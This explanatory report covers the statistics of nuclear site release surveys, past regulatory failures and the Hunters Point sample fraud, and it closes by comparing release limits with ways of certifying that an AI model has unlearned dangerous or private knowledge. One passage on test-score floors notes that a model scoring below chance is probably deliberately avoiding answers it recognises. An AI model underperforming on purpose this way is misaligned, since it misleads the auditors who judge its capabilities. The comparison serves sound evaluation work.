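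They also proposed handling changing background by comparing each reading with others taken shortly before and after it on the same path, so that a slow rise in background no longer looks like a source. In their simulations, this met the planned error rates better than a fixed threshold did when the contamination was confined to small areas. It does less well with widespread contamination, because the neighboring readings are then high too. Their calculation also assumes that the logged readings are simply totals of the clicks, and they acknowledge that nobody has properly studied how much the readings differ from those totals.

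### The limit for a small patch

The wide-area limit would be too strict for a small patch. Its dose model assumes contamination across the whole area where a person lives or works, and someone who occasionally walks over a patch of the same concentration receives less. Analysts rerun the model with a smaller contaminated area to find out how much less, and state the result as an area factor:

area factor = dose from the whole area ÷ dose from the patch, at the same concentration

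small-area limit = area factor × wide-area limit

MARSSIM abbreviates the small-area limit as DCGLEMC. In the company's hall, the area factor for 13.9 square meters is about 1.4, so the small-area limit is 2,700 counts a minute above background, compared with 1,900 for the whole unit.

Area factors depend on how people are exposed to the radionuclide. The first revision of MARSSIM included illustrative values for soil. For cobalt-60, the factor is about 10 for a patch of 1 square meter, 2.1 for 10 square meters and 1.2 for 100. For americium-241, the factors for the same areas are about 200, 96 and 13. They are higher because americium mainly harms people who swallow it or breathe it in, and a patch of 10 square meters supplies little of a household's food or dust. A person's gamma dose from cobalt comes mostly from the nearest ground.

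A high area factor therefore allows a very high concentration, but its reliability depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave. If a family put their vegetable bed on the americium patch, the patch would supply much more of their food than the model accounts for.

### When the scan limit is too high

In Class 1 areas, MARSSIM uses the small-area limit to connect the scan with the sampling grid. The planners proceed as follows:

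1. They divide the unit's area by the number of measurements that the statistical test needs. This gives the area that each measurement represents.
2. They find the area factor for a patch of that size and calculate its small-area limit.
3. If the scan can detect that concentration, they keep the grid.
4. If it can't, they divide the scan MDC by the wide-area limit. This gives the area factor that a patch must have for the scan to detect it at its own limit.
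5. They find the patch size with that area factor, and divide the unit's area by it to get the new, larger number of measurements.

In the company's hall, the planners could stop at the third step. Their less sensitive scanning instrument, a wide floor monitor, could detect 3,600 decays a minute per 100 square centimeters. That is below even the wide-area limit of 5,000, so EPA needed no extra measurements for small areas of high activity.

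For the field of 2,000 square meters, the Sign test needed 29 samples, each representing 69 square meters. For cobalt-60, a patch of that size has an area factor of about 1.3, so the small-area limit is about 180 becquerels per kilogram. If the planners assume a 60 percent false alarm rate, as in the first row of the earlier table, the scan limit is 130 becquerels per kilogram. This is below the small-area limit, so the 29 samples are enough.

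With a 25 percent false alarm rate, the scan limit rises to 215. Dividing by 140 gives a required area factor of about 1.5, which corresponds to a patch of nearly 30 square meters, and the unit needs about 70 samples. With a 5 percent rate, it needs about 210 samples. The soil and the instrument are the same in all three cases, so an owner has a financial reason to assume that the surveyors will stop at almost every fluctuation in the reading. A regulator could test that assumption by asking how often they actually stopped.

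The rule works because a patch too weak for the scan to detect is either small enough to be within the limit for its size or large enough for the grid to hit. But the grid still misses a round patch with the same area as one grid cell about 4 percent of the time, and it misses a long, narrow patch of that area, such as the strip under a leaking pipe, more often.

MARSSIM doesn't require this adjustment in Class 2 and Class 3 areas, where surveyors expect no reading above the wide-area limit, so the scan there can be quite insensitive. At the example company, the scan MDC for the lawn was 185 becquerels per kilogram, so surveyors could have walked over soil above the limit of 140 without detecting it. The case for releasing the lawn depended mostly on its history and its soil samples.

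### From a flagged reading to a decision

Surveyors compare every fixed measurement, and every spot flagged in the scan, with an investigation level, which in a Class 1 unit is normally the small-area limit. MARSSIM calls this the elevated measurement comparison. Unlike the Sign test or the rank sum test, it can hold back a unit because of a single reading, and it can't justify release by itself.

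A high reading doesn't automatically fail the unit. If a repeat measurement confirms it, the surveyors map the edges of the high-activity area and take more measurements inside it to find its average concentration. They compare that average with the small-area limit for the area's actual size, which may differ from the size assumed in planning. If the average exceeds that limit, the owner has to remove material.

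The highest of the 10 fixed readings in the company's hall was 2,504 counts a minute. That is below 2,700 even with background included, so EPA found no evidence of a small area of high activity. But 10 points 4 meters apart would usually miss a 2-meter patch, so the scan is better evidence of whether there was one. The unit still failed, because its general level was too close to the wide-area limit.

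A patch that meets its own limit can still push the unit over the release criterion, because the same person receives a dose from the patch and from the ground around it. MARSSIM therefore adds the two:

m/L + (C − m)/(F × L) < 1

Here m is the average concentration in the rest of the unit, C is the average in the patch, L is the wide-area limit and F is the patch's area factor. The second term counts only the patch's excess over m, since the first term already accounts for m.

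Suppose that a field averages 90 becquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram and contains a 10-square-meter patch at 200. The field's average is below its limit of 140, and the patch is below its own limit of 2.1 × 140, or 294. But the field fails because the sum 90/140 + (200 − 90)/294 is about 1.02, which is above 1. If the owner reduces the patch to 180, the sum falls to 0.95 and the field passes. Each further patch adds another term, so a second patch at 180 would raise the sum to 1.26. This prevents an owner from leaving many patches that are each just within the limit.

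### Surveys by scanning alone

If the scan is sensitive enough to measure concentrations near the wide-area limit, and the instrument logs its readings, surveyors may not need fixed measurements. The second revision of MARSSIM allows these scan-only surveys, which rely on the upper confidence limit on the mean.

With so many readings, the sampling error is very small. One of the NRC's background surveys contains 13,601 readings with a standard deviation of 726 counts a minute. If the readings were independent, the upper confidence limit would be only about 10 counts a minute above the mean, which is equivalent to less than 1 becquerel per kilogram of cobalt-60 in soil.

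More readings don't reduce the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a scan gives an average of 120 becquerels per kilogram, with an upper confidence limit of 121. If the detector registers 20 percent fewer counts per becquerel than the surveyors assumed, perhaps because the cobalt lies deeper, the true average is 150 and the field exceeds its limit of 140. The surveyors can find this error by sending soil samples to a laboratory, but a scan-only survey may not include any.

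Subtracting the wrong background can cause errors of the same size. In another NRC example, background averages about 9,060 counts a minute on soil and about 7,650 on roadways. If surveyors subtracted the roadway background from readings on soil, they would report roughly 120 becquerels of cobalt per kilogram in clean ground. If they subtracted the soil background from readings on a contaminated roadway, they would miss about the same amount.

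Under the revision, planners should set a maximum uncertainty for each measurement method as well as a maximum MDC. A surveyor looking for a hot patch needs a low MDC to detect it. The limit on uncertainty matters when readings will be averaged and compared with a limit on concentration, because a detector that responds to very little cobalt can still be off by a third in measuring it.

At the example company, the planners allowed an uncertainty at the wide-area limit of up to 10 percent for fixed measurements and soil samples, and up to 33 percent for scans, or about 47 becquerels per kilogram for the soil scan. This combined figure can include both random variation, which averages out over thousands of readings, and calibration errors, which don't. If a survey uses scanning alone, the regulator needs to know how much of the 33 percent comes from each.

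### Particles and buried material

MARSSIM excludes discrete radioactive particles, and a single speck of cobalt-60 shows why. Suppose a speck containing 37,000 becquerels (one microcurie) lies in the top 15 centimeters of a 2,000-square-meter field. Averaged over that layer's 450 metric tons of soil, it adds 0.08 becquerels per kilogram, far too little to affect any comparison with a limit of 140. The chance that one of 29 one-kilogram samples contains it is about 1 in 15,000.

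The small-area limit doesn't solve the problem, because its dose model assumes that radioactive material is spread through a patch of soil and that people take in small amounts of it with dust and food. But a particle can stick to someone's skin or enter the body whole, and the dose then depends on that one event. Dividing the particle's activity by the area of a patch gives a concentration that nobody is exposed to.

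Scanning is much more likely than sampling to find a particle that emits gamma rays and lies near the surface. But planners would need a scan limit in becquerels per particle, calculated for different depths and for a detector that passes to one side of the particle. The standard scan limit is for a patch of a quarter of a square meter, so it doesn't provide that.

Surface scans can also miss buried sources. Half a meter of soil stops about 99 percent of cobalt's direct gamma rays. Surveyors can use a stationary germanium detector, but it has similar limits. The NRC says that under normal conditions it won't detect a one-microcurie source buried more than 50 centimeters deep. With long counting times on clean soil, it can sometimes detect strong sources as deep as 5 meters.

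When an owner digs out contaminated soil, surveyors can scan and sample the floor of the pit before anyone fills it in. To check buried soil that stays in place, they have to drill. If they drilled 29 holes on a regular grid in the 2,000-square-meter field, they would have a 77 percent chance of missing a buried trench 2 meters wide and 8 meters long, and a surface scan could not check the buried soil between the holes. The NRC staff's separate interim guidance for the subsurface covers dose modeling as well as surveys, because the dose from deep soil depends on whether someone later digs it up or drinks the water beneath it. Surveyors rely heavily on the site's records to choose where to drill, and a trench missing from those records may lie under clean soil that passes every surface test.

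## Evidence from released sites: independent checks, errors and fraud

A test with a 5 percent error rate will seldom pass a unit that exceeds the limit, if the samples came from that unit and the laboratory measured them correctly. The test can't verify either condition, so regulators have to watch the work, repeat some of the measurements, and look for inconsistencies in the data. They have sometimes missed contamination at many times the limit.

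### Who checks the owner's survey

The owner, or a contractor the owner pays, carries out the final status survey. NRC inspectors visit during cleanup to check whether the crews are following the approved plan. NRC staff then review the survey reports, which can be too many to check line by line. When one owner submitted 63 surveys of open land in 2021, staff reviewed them in "horizontal" and "vertical" slices, reading the data summaries for every survey and verifying the owner's calculations, presumably for a smaller selection.

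The NRC can also order a confirmatory survey, in which an independent team remeasures part of the site with its own instruments. The agency usually gives this work to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE). Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), a nonprofit consortium, manages ORISE for DOE.

The team can take its own samples or split the owner's. To split a sample, technicians mix the soil, divide it, and send half to each side's laboratory. The two results will differ somewhat because each has its own uncertainty, so the reviewers compare the difference with the combined uncertainty:

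(difference between the results) ÷ √(u₁² + u₂²)

Suppose the owner's laboratory reports 100 becquerels per kilogram with an uncertainty of 10, and the other reports 130 with an uncertainty of 12. The difference is 30 and the combined uncertainty is 15.6, so the ratio of the two is 1.9. A common rule of thumb is that results agree if this ratio is no more than 2 or 3, so these two agree. If the second result were 150, the ratio would be 3.2 and someone would have to find out which laboratory was wrong.

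Splitting a sample between two laboratories checks the measurement but not whether the crew collected the soil from the right place. If the soil came from the wrong place, both laboratories will still measure it correctly and agree. To check the crew's sampling, the confirmatory team has to return to the marked spot and take its own sample.

A small confirmatory survey is much better at exposing widespread fraud than occasional fraud, because it checks only some of a site's units. Suppose a crew faked the samples in 5 of a site's 100 units, and the team picks 10 units at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the five is 42 percent. If the crew faked half the units, the chance of picking at least one is over 99.9 percent. Even if it does pick a faked unit, the team will notice only if the ground there is more contaminated than the owner reported.

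### What confirmatory surveys have found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described several confirmatory surveys in *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), its report on the NRC's decommissioning work. One was at a General Electric plant in San Jose, California, that had made fuel for power reactors. In 1982, the company asked to end its license. It had surveyed the two buildings where most of the contamination seemed to have occurred and concluded that both met the NRC's guidelines.

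The NRC surveyed the buildings at least five times between August 1982 and September 1984, and four of those surveys found contamination above the guidelines. One spot had eight times the permitted level. Inspectors also took 13 soil samples. Four exceeded the guidelines, the worst by a factor of 77. General Electric had to remove interior walls, concrete floors, drains and parts of a roof before the NRC terminated the license in August 1985.

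ORAU found a similar discrepancy at a Texas Instruments plant in Attleboro, Massachusetts. The company reported in January 1983 that the radioactive material buried there was weak enough to leave in place. In April 1984 ORAU found contamination at 7 to 68 times the guidelines, mostly within a suspected burial site. It also found a groundwater sample at six times the drinking-water standard.

A factor of 77 is far too large to be explained by bad luck in sampling near a limit. The owners had apparently measured the wrong places or too few of them, and repeating their statistical tests on the same data would have given the same wrong answer. We can't use the figures to estimate what share of the San Jose soil was contaminated, because inspectors may have chosen spots that looked suspicious.

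### Licenses terminated before MARSSIM

GAO also examined eight nuclear fuel companies in detail. Most had already obtained the release of some buildings or land. It found that the NRC had released property at two of them where contamination exceeded the agency's guidelines, which dated from the early 1970s.

One of the two sites was a fuel laboratory near Pawling, New York, on 1,170 acres around a lake. A contractor surveyed the site for its owner, Gulf United Nuclear Corporation, but took too few soil samples and none of the lake's sediment. The NRC did a confirmatory survey and found several areas that needed more work. The company reported that it had cleaned them, and the NRC terminated the license in July 1975.

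Four years later the National Park Service bought the land for the Appalachian Trail. A survey for the Park Service in 1984 found a small area at 35 times the guidelines. A committee of local people was still worried about the drains, the buildings and the lake, so the Park Service hired ORAU. The lake and drains were within the guidelines, but ORAU found floors in the plutonium building at up to 320 times the guideline for cesium-137. There were also 12 contaminated patches of soil outside, one with plutonium at 100 times the agreed limit.

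The owner's survey failed at Pawling, and the NRC's confirmatory survey did not correct the failure. The error was found because a new owner had a reason to measure again and the neighbors kept asking questions. ORAU's project manager told GAO that the NRC should not have released the site. He also thought a fuller survey would find more contamination, since his team had taken only a few measurements in each building.

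At the other site, in Erwin, Tennessee, the confirmatory survey detected excess contamination, but the NRC released the land anyway. Nuclear Fuel Services had discharged uranium and thorium waste into ponds that drained into a stream, and it reported that the old stream bed met the guidelines. The NRC's survey found soil at 1.5 to 4.4 times the permitted level. The agency released about 36,000 square feet in 1980. Its staff reasoned that the guidelines were a target and not an absolute limit, that seven feet of dirt would cover the soil, and that the average was within the guidelines.

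MARSSIM also lets small patches exceed the wide-area limit, so the argument about the average has some basis. But it caps the contamination in each patch according to the patch's size, so an owner can't rely on a low average alone.

For the other six companies, GAO couldn't tell whether the NRC had made similar mistakes, because the records were missing or incomplete. The NRC had terminated a Westinghouse license in Pennsylvania without specifying which buildings it was releasing. Its files on San Jose contained only drafts and a brief summary of General Electric's surveys. Five of the eight companies had buried waste on their land, and four of those lacked complete records of it. The NRC required its own staff to keep decommissioning records for only about 10 years.

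GAO had already found gaps in a random sample of files in 1976. When the NRC went back through 668 of its files, it judged 54 questionable. ORAU later reviewed the files of 59 closed research and test reactors, and its *Docket File Reviews* (1991) came with a list of decommissioning records missing from those files.

The NRC responded to GAO in 1990 by hiring Oak Ridge National Laboratory to go through the file of every materials license that it or its predecessor had ever terminated. GAO reported in a 1995 follow-up, also titled *Nuclear Regulation*, that the NRC had covered about 75 percent of the licenses, found 22 sites above its guidelines, and still needed more information on 895 others. Buckley (2001), in *Final Report on Results of Terminated License Reviews*, gave the final count:

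| Stage of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| License files examined, for licenses terminated through 1994 | Over 37,000 |
| Flagged, unsealed radioactive material | About 675 |
| Flagged, sealed sources not fully accounted for | 565 |
| Sites found above the criteria for unrestricted release | 40 |

By then the NRC had closed 18 of the 40 cases and passed 11 to states or the Air Force. Eight sites were being cleaned up and three were under review.

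According to Buckley, the 40 sites were about 0.1 percent of the licenses reviewed. That figure is a minimum, because the laboratory reviewed files and did not measure the sites themselves. If a file contained a complete survey with good results, the site would not have been flagged even if it was contaminated. The NRC referred some of the flagged cases to states, and the 40 may not include all the contaminated sites the states found. Many of the 37,000 licenses probably covered only sealed sources or small amounts of material, which were unlikely to contaminate a site, so the percentage is probably lower than it would be for fuel plants.

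### Switched soil at Hunters Point

Most of the errors in the old files came from poor records and limited surveys. At the Hunters Point Naval Shipyard in San Francisco, however, the contractor's survey crews faked their samples.

After World War II, the Navy used the Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco to clean ships that had been near atomic weapons tests and to run a radiological defense laboratory. EPA put the shipyard on the Superfund list in 1989. The Navy therefore has to satisfy EPA and state agencies, parcel by parcel, before the city can take over the land for housing. From 2003 to 2014, the Navy paid the engineering company Tetra Tech EC to find and remove the radioactive contamination, according to SFist's *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard* (2026).

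Crews were supposed to take soil from marked places in each survey unit, bag and label it, and send it to a laboratory. If a sample exceeded the limit, they had to remove more soil and resample until every sample passed. Two supervisors later admitted using clean dirt instead, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced For Falsifying Former Hunter's Point Naval Shipyard*. Justin Hubbard drove his company truck to an area outside the unit, filled a bucket with clean dirt, and put it in bags whose bar codes gave the wrong location. On May 31, 2012, he switched the samples for four survey units. Stephen Rolfe told his team to fetch clean dirt about 20 times that year.

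No statistical test for release could have caught the switched samples. Clean soil from elsewhere on the base is below the limit, so it passes the Sign test easily, and a unit with switched samples would usually look better than an honestly surveyed one. A lower α or more samples would have made no difference, because the crew would just have collected more clean soil.

### How the data gave the crews away

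The Navy's own quality control staff noticed discrepancies in the soil results in 2012 and ordered an investigation, new samples and more digging. The U.S. Navy (2018) described this as part of its normal review procedures. The problem seemed limited until former workers made much broader allegations, including that supervisors had ordered the switching, that surveyors had moved their detectors too fast or held them too far from the ground, and that crews had deliberately sampled where the scan readings were lowest.

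In 2017 the Navy reviewed the contractor's data for Parcels B and G, which contained about 40 percent of the soil survey units the company had worked on. EPA and two California agencies then examined the same data with specialists in health physics, geology and statistics. The table lists some of the findings in EPA (2017). "The 43 units" are trenches in Parcel G that the Navy had not planned to sample again.

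| Sign in the data | Why it is suspicious | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gamma readings that hardly vary | The surveyor may have left the detector in one place | A third of the 43 units |
| Scan results that don't fit the fixed readings | Both should come from the same ground | Over half of the 43 units |
| Samples from the highest-reading spots lower than random samples | They should be higher | A few trenches in Parcel G |
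| A scan that called for extra samples, but no samples | The crew skipped a required step | Nearly a third of Parcel G trenches |
| Different weights for the same sample at two laboratories | The laboratories may not have had the same soil | Some samples in Parcel B |
| No scan or fixed gamma data | Nobody can check the work | A quarter of Parcel B trench reports |

Ten readings on clean concrete, from MARSSIM's example of the source company, show how large the first sign would be. Their standard deviation was 56 counts a minute. If a surveyor never moved the detector, the standard deviation would be about 17, from random decay alone. If readings on that concrete follow a bell curve, ten readings actually taken at different points would vary so little less than one time in 1,000.

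EPA's reviewers also plotted the results from each unit to check whether the samples looked like soil from one place. Readings from fairly uniform ground usually form a single cluster with a few outliers, but some of the plots suggested that the samples in a unit came from several sources. In four trench units, an off-site laboratory had reported unusually low or zero values for actinium-228 in some samples. Natural thorium in ordinary soil produces actinium-228, so a true value of zero is almost impossible. The low values point to poor laboratory work, which may have been unrelated to the switched samples.

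The reviewers checked whether the readings were believable as a set, whereas a release test checks whether they are low enough. For this they needed raw data that the release decision hardly used, such as sample weights, scan logs and results for natural radionuclides. They also checked who had done the work. Of the forms for the 43 units, 23 named someone connected with the allegations, although EPA cautioned that this didn't prove the person had falsified anything in that unit.

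| Area | Survey units the Navy would resample | Further units the regulators questioned | Total suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel B | 15 percent | 76 percent | 90 percent |
| Parcel G | 49 percent | 49 percent | 97 percent |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

"Suspect" covers missing data and poor laboratory work as well as signs of deliberate falsification, of which EPA saw fewer in Parcel B than in Parcel G. The percentages mean that the data could not support a decision about the ground either way, not that 90 percent of it was contaminated.

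A later EPA review covered other parts of the shipyard. According to PEER, a campaign group that obtained the review, the Navy questioned 61 percent of the soil units there and EPA another 32 percent, and only 6 percent showed no signs of falsification. PEER also quoted a March 2018 Navy report on 28 buildings as finding improper scan speeds in nearly all survey units and concluding that "the surveys have been falsified and cannot be used".

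The Navy and regulators had already reviewed much of this data, evidently without looking for fraud. The Navy's draft cited their earlier approval of the data's quality as a reason not to assess it again, but EPA rejected that reasoning.

The Navy also proposed reanalyzing stored samples, and EPA rejected this too. The crews had not recorded satellite coordinates for most samples, some of the forms that track who handled a sample were missing or false, and former workers said that samples had spilled on the storeroom floor. A second analysis could measure what was in a sample bag but could not establish where the soil had come from, so the only remedy was to sample the ground again.

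### Penalties and retesting

The NRC concluded in February 2016 that Tetra Tech had failed to make reasonable surveys of the soil. Rolfe and Hubbard pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsifying records. In 2018, Judge James Donato sentenced each to eight months in prison, with fines of $2,000 and $10,000. The federal government also joined three whistleblower lawsuits, as the Justice Department announced in *United States Joins Lawsuits Against Tetra Tech EC Inc. Alleging False Claims*.

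The company itself settled much later. In January 2025, the government filed a proposed agreement in which Tetra Tech agreed to pay $40 million to settle its Superfund claim, according to the Justice Department's *Notice of Lodging of Proposed Consent Decree*. A second settlement, for $57 million, covers claims that the company billed the Navy for work it never did (Lyskawa, 2026, *Calif. Judge OKs $57M Deal On Former Navy Site's Cleanup*). The court refused to approve that deal in November 2025, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Tetra Tech EC, Inc*, but approved it in August 2026. Nearly $12 million of it goes to seven former workers who reported the fraud (Mission Local, 2026).

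In the same month, however, Donato ruled that more than 300 people who had bought homes at the shipyard could not recover lost property value from Tetra Tech, SFist reported. He found that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, allows claims for bodily injury from radiation but not for economic loss. The developers had paid $6.3 million in 2022 to settle claims that they failed to tell buyers enough about the contamination.

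Retesting has been slow and remains in dispute. In a notice of intent to sue, the community group Greenaction (2024) argued that the EPA-approved work plans require the Navy to retest all of Tetra Tech's work. The Navy has since found more radioactive material, most recently in spring 2026, and cleanup may take another decade, according to Mission Local.

The retests also need a better measure of background. The Navy had used a background of 0.485 picocuries of radium-226 per gram, or about 18 becquerels per kilogram, though it said typical American soil has twice that and some has eight times as much. It warned that natural radium at the shipyard could exceed the release criterion. EPA replied that the Navy had no local data to support this and asked it to take new background samples for each area. Without them, nobody could tell whether a high radium result came from the shipyard's work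 or from the local rock.

### Particles at Zion

Surveyors at the Zion nuclear power plant in Illinois had a problem that honest sampling could not solve. The plant's two reactors ran from 1973 to 1997, and the company ZionSolutions took over the licenses in 2010 to dismantle the reactors. The NRC approved the company's license termination plan in a letter, *Zion Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2* (2018), almost four years after the application.

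The surveys followed MARSSIM. For one Class 3 unit of open land, ZionSolutions used the Sign test with both error rates set at 5 percent, according to a survey record filed with the NRC. But the site also raised concerns about discrete radioactive particles, which MARSSIM excludes because soil samples almost always miss them.

ZionSolutions therefore had to make a separate case. In April 2022 the NRC released the first version of the company's particle survey, *Zion Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2, Technical Support Document 2022-001* (2022). A second revision followed in November, listed at 1,651 pages (Yetter, 2022, *Zion Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2*). It came in a package with revised records of the final status surveys (*Zion Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2*, 2022).

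TMIA's *NRC Releases Zion Nuclear Power Plant Site for Unrestricted Public Use* (2023) reports that the NRC released the site in November 2023. That was 19 months after the first particle report. The particles may well have caused some of that delay, but the dates alone don't prove it, since the NRC was also reviewing the rest of the survey then.

The agency issued interim guidance on particles in September 2024, after the Zion decision. The guidance covers any stage of decommissioning, and in it the agency asks reviewers to check both how the owner prevents particles from spreading and how surveyors search for them. Preventing the spread is much easier than searching for particles, because a crew that cuts up a reactor inside a sealed tent knows where the fragments are.

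### How often release is wrong

If a survey plan sets the error rate α at 5 percent, at most 5 percent of units that are over the limit will pass. The share of released units that are over the limit is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the surveyed units were over the limit.

Suppose owners survey 1,000 units. Fifty are just over the limit and pass 5 percent of the time, and the other 950 are clean enough to pass 95 percent of the time. About 903 clean units and 2 or 3 contaminated ones will pass, so about 0.3 percent of the released units will be over the limit. If half the units had been over the limit, 475 clean units and 25 contaminated ones would have passed, and 5 percent of the released units would have been over the limit. Careful cleanup before the final survey therefore reduces wrongful releases even if the test stays the same.

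Now suppose a crew switches the samples in 10 of the 50 contaminated units. All 10 pass, along with about 2 of the remaining 40, for a total of 12. Cutting α from 5 to 1 percent would lower the total only to between 10 and 11, and clean units would fail more often unless surveyors took more samples. At least if fraud is that common, a regulator would do better to spend money on unannounced visits to the sampling crews than on more samples. More samples per unit would also not reveal an unrecorded spill on land classified as non-impacted.

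The old files can't show how common such failures are. GAO found contaminated releases at two of eight companies, but it did not choose the companies at random. Even in a random sample, two failures out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. The later file review gives a rate of about 0.1 percent, but it could find only problems that had left a trace on paper. The switched samples at Hunters Point, for example, would have produced a complete file with passing results.

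Estimating the true rate would mean surveying released sites again, which owners and regulators seldom have a reason to do. If surveyors went back to 300 released sites chosen at random and found none over the limit, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. In 2001 the NRC was terminating 300 to 400 licenses a year, so the sample would be about one year's worth. Confirming a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 sites. The sites would have to be chosen at random because cases discovered by chance or through tips don't show the overall rate. Pawling came to light only after the Park Service bought the land, and much of what investigators learned at Hunters Point came from people who had worked there.

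## What could serve as a release limit for knowledge in a model

At a nuclear site, a chain of conversions connects an added risk of cancer to the counts on a surveyor's instrument. An auditor certifying that an AI model has lost certain knowledge needs an equivalent for each step. No published work seems to have made the comparison, so the right-hand column of this table is only a proposal.

| Step | Nuclear site | AI model |
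|---|---|---|
| Harm | Added cancers | Deaths in an attack that the model made possible, or exposure of someone's private life |
| Dose | Millirem a year to the average member of the critical group | Uplift: how much likelier a person is to succeed with the model than without it |
| Concentration | Becquerels per kilogram of soil | Amount of residual knowledge, on a scale that nobody has agreed |
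| Reading | Counts per minute | Share of test questions answered correctly, or the probability given to the right answer |
| Background | Radiation that the owner did not cause | What the model would know without the targeted data |
| Survey unit | A bounded area with a similar history | A topic, a data source or a person |

Researchers and AI companies already use three kinds of limit, each with a counterpart in the release of nuclear sites. Comparing a model with a retrained reference model is like comparing a site with background radiation. A limit on a test score is like a limit on an instrument reading, and a capability threshold is like a limit on dose.

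### The retrained model as the limit

The argument for this limit is strongest for private data. Someone who asks a company to erase her medical record can't reasonably demand more than a model that was never trained on the record, and applying this limit doesn't require anyone to estimate how much harm the record could do.

Two runs of the same training give slightly different models, so the definition compares probabilities. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, set it out for M, the model that unlearning produces, and A, the model that retraining produces. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

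e^(−ε) × (Pr[A in T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A in T] + δ

T might be the set of all models that complete a certain sentence with the patient's diagnosis. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining are equally likely to produce a model in T, and the same holds for any other set. A larger ε lets the two probabilities differ by a larger factor, and δ allows a small further difference.

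To see what a value of ε means, suppose the auditor presumes that she has a retrained model and looks for evidence against it. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, give the trade-off between her two errors. If she wrongly rejects 5 percent of retrained models and δ is zero, the best possible test has these limits:

| ε | Highest possible chance of detecting an unlearned model |
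|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 percent |
| 1 | 13.6 percent |
| 2 | 36.9 percent |
| 3 | 95.3 percent |

An auditor who ignored the model and rejected at random would score 5 percent. At an ε of 1, an auditor with full access to the weights can do only a little better. At an ε of 3, the guarantee offers almost no protection. Choosing ε is therefore a policy decision, as choosing the 25 millirem limit was.

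The mathematical proofs don't yet cover large language models. Pandey and colleagues show that earlier proofs rely on conditions that fail even for simple regression once a model has about as many parameters as training examples. Their own proof covers regression-type models of that size, but only if the number of deleted examples grows more slowly than the fourth root of the total number of examples. (The fourth root of a million is about 32.) A developer who claims a value of ε for a language model therefore needs to support the claim with an empirical audit.

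The guarantee also applies to a procedure rather than to the particular model an auditor has. Hsu and colleagues show that the protection can be weaker for a single model when someone slightly alters the inputs. They tested image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs. For more than 7 percent of the deleted images, the unlearned model still recognized versions with changes too small for a person to notice, while a retrained model tended to fail on them.

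An auditor who has a retrained model still needs to know how much retrained models differ from each other. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models, then retrained the models without the facts to be forgotten. For a typical model family, two retrainings differed by 0.93 nats or less on nine out of ten facts. A nat is a unit of the model's error, and a difference of 0.93 nats means that one model gives the right words 2.5 times the probability the other does. In the family that varied most, the figure was 2.92 nats, or more than 18 times the probability.

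They also tried fixed pass marks, including limits on damage to facts a model should keep. The retrained reference passed every mark in only 1 of 45 trials. The original model, which had lost nothing, failed the mark for retained facts in 41. Clean fields would similarly fail if a regulator set a site limit below natural background.

Equivalence to a retrained model is much less convincing as a limit for dangerous knowledge. A site's release criterion excludes background radiation because the owner didn't put it there. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, the harm is the same whether the help came from the deleted papers or from the textbooks that stayed in the training set.

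Yang and Yeung found a harmless example in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. A model retrained without a tenth of the authors had an error of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on those authors' facts, compared with about 8 on new questions, because the remaining text made the missing answers easy to guess. Yang and Yeung propose a check that doesn't require retraining. The tester takes the model from before it learned the facts, puts the related evidence in its prompt, and measures how well it predicts the facts. In a controlled experiment, the result had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the original and retrained models.

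Some methods explicitly aim to reduce a model's knowledge only to background. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) describes a way to remove only the marginal information that a data source adds to the rest of the training set. That suits a copyright or privacy claim, but it would leave a pathogen protocol in place if another source also contained it. Current methods may not even reach background, since *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that an adversary can tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

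### A test score as the limit

The release limit could be a test score, which a developer can measure in an afternoon without retraining anything. The WMDP benchmark, which unlearning researchers often use, has 3,668 four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that only guesses gets about 25 percent right. A regulator could publish a limit of, say, 30 percent for every developer. Unlike the retrained reference, this limit would count dangerous knowledge regardless of where the model learned it.

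An average score can hide knowledge of a critical step. Suppose a test has 200 four-choice questions, 10 of which cover the hardest step in making a pathogen. A model that knows all 10 and guesses on the rest will average (10 + 47.5)/200, or about 29 percent, and pass. MARSSIM deals with the same problem at sites through the small-area limit. A test would need separate, strict limits for critical steps.

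A sensible limit on test scores would have a floor as well as a ceiling. On a long four-option test, the floor would be near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. A model that scores 10 percent is probably avoiding correct answers, which it can do only if it can recognize them.

The wording of the test questions can also mislead. Yang and Yeung studied unlearned models that seemed adequate because they matched the retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. On paraphrased questions, the models' error on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them, which means they gave the right words about 17 times as much probability as they should have.

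Even a perfect set of questions would give an uncalibrated score. Surveyors at the example company could convert their counter's readings into decays because they knew it registered 30 percent of the decays beneath it. Nobody knows what share of WMDP questions a model must answer correctly before it can help someone in a laboratory.

### A capability threshold as the limit

AI companies have written limits based on harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, labels this threshold CB-1.

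The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic suggests judging what the team would need without the model by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

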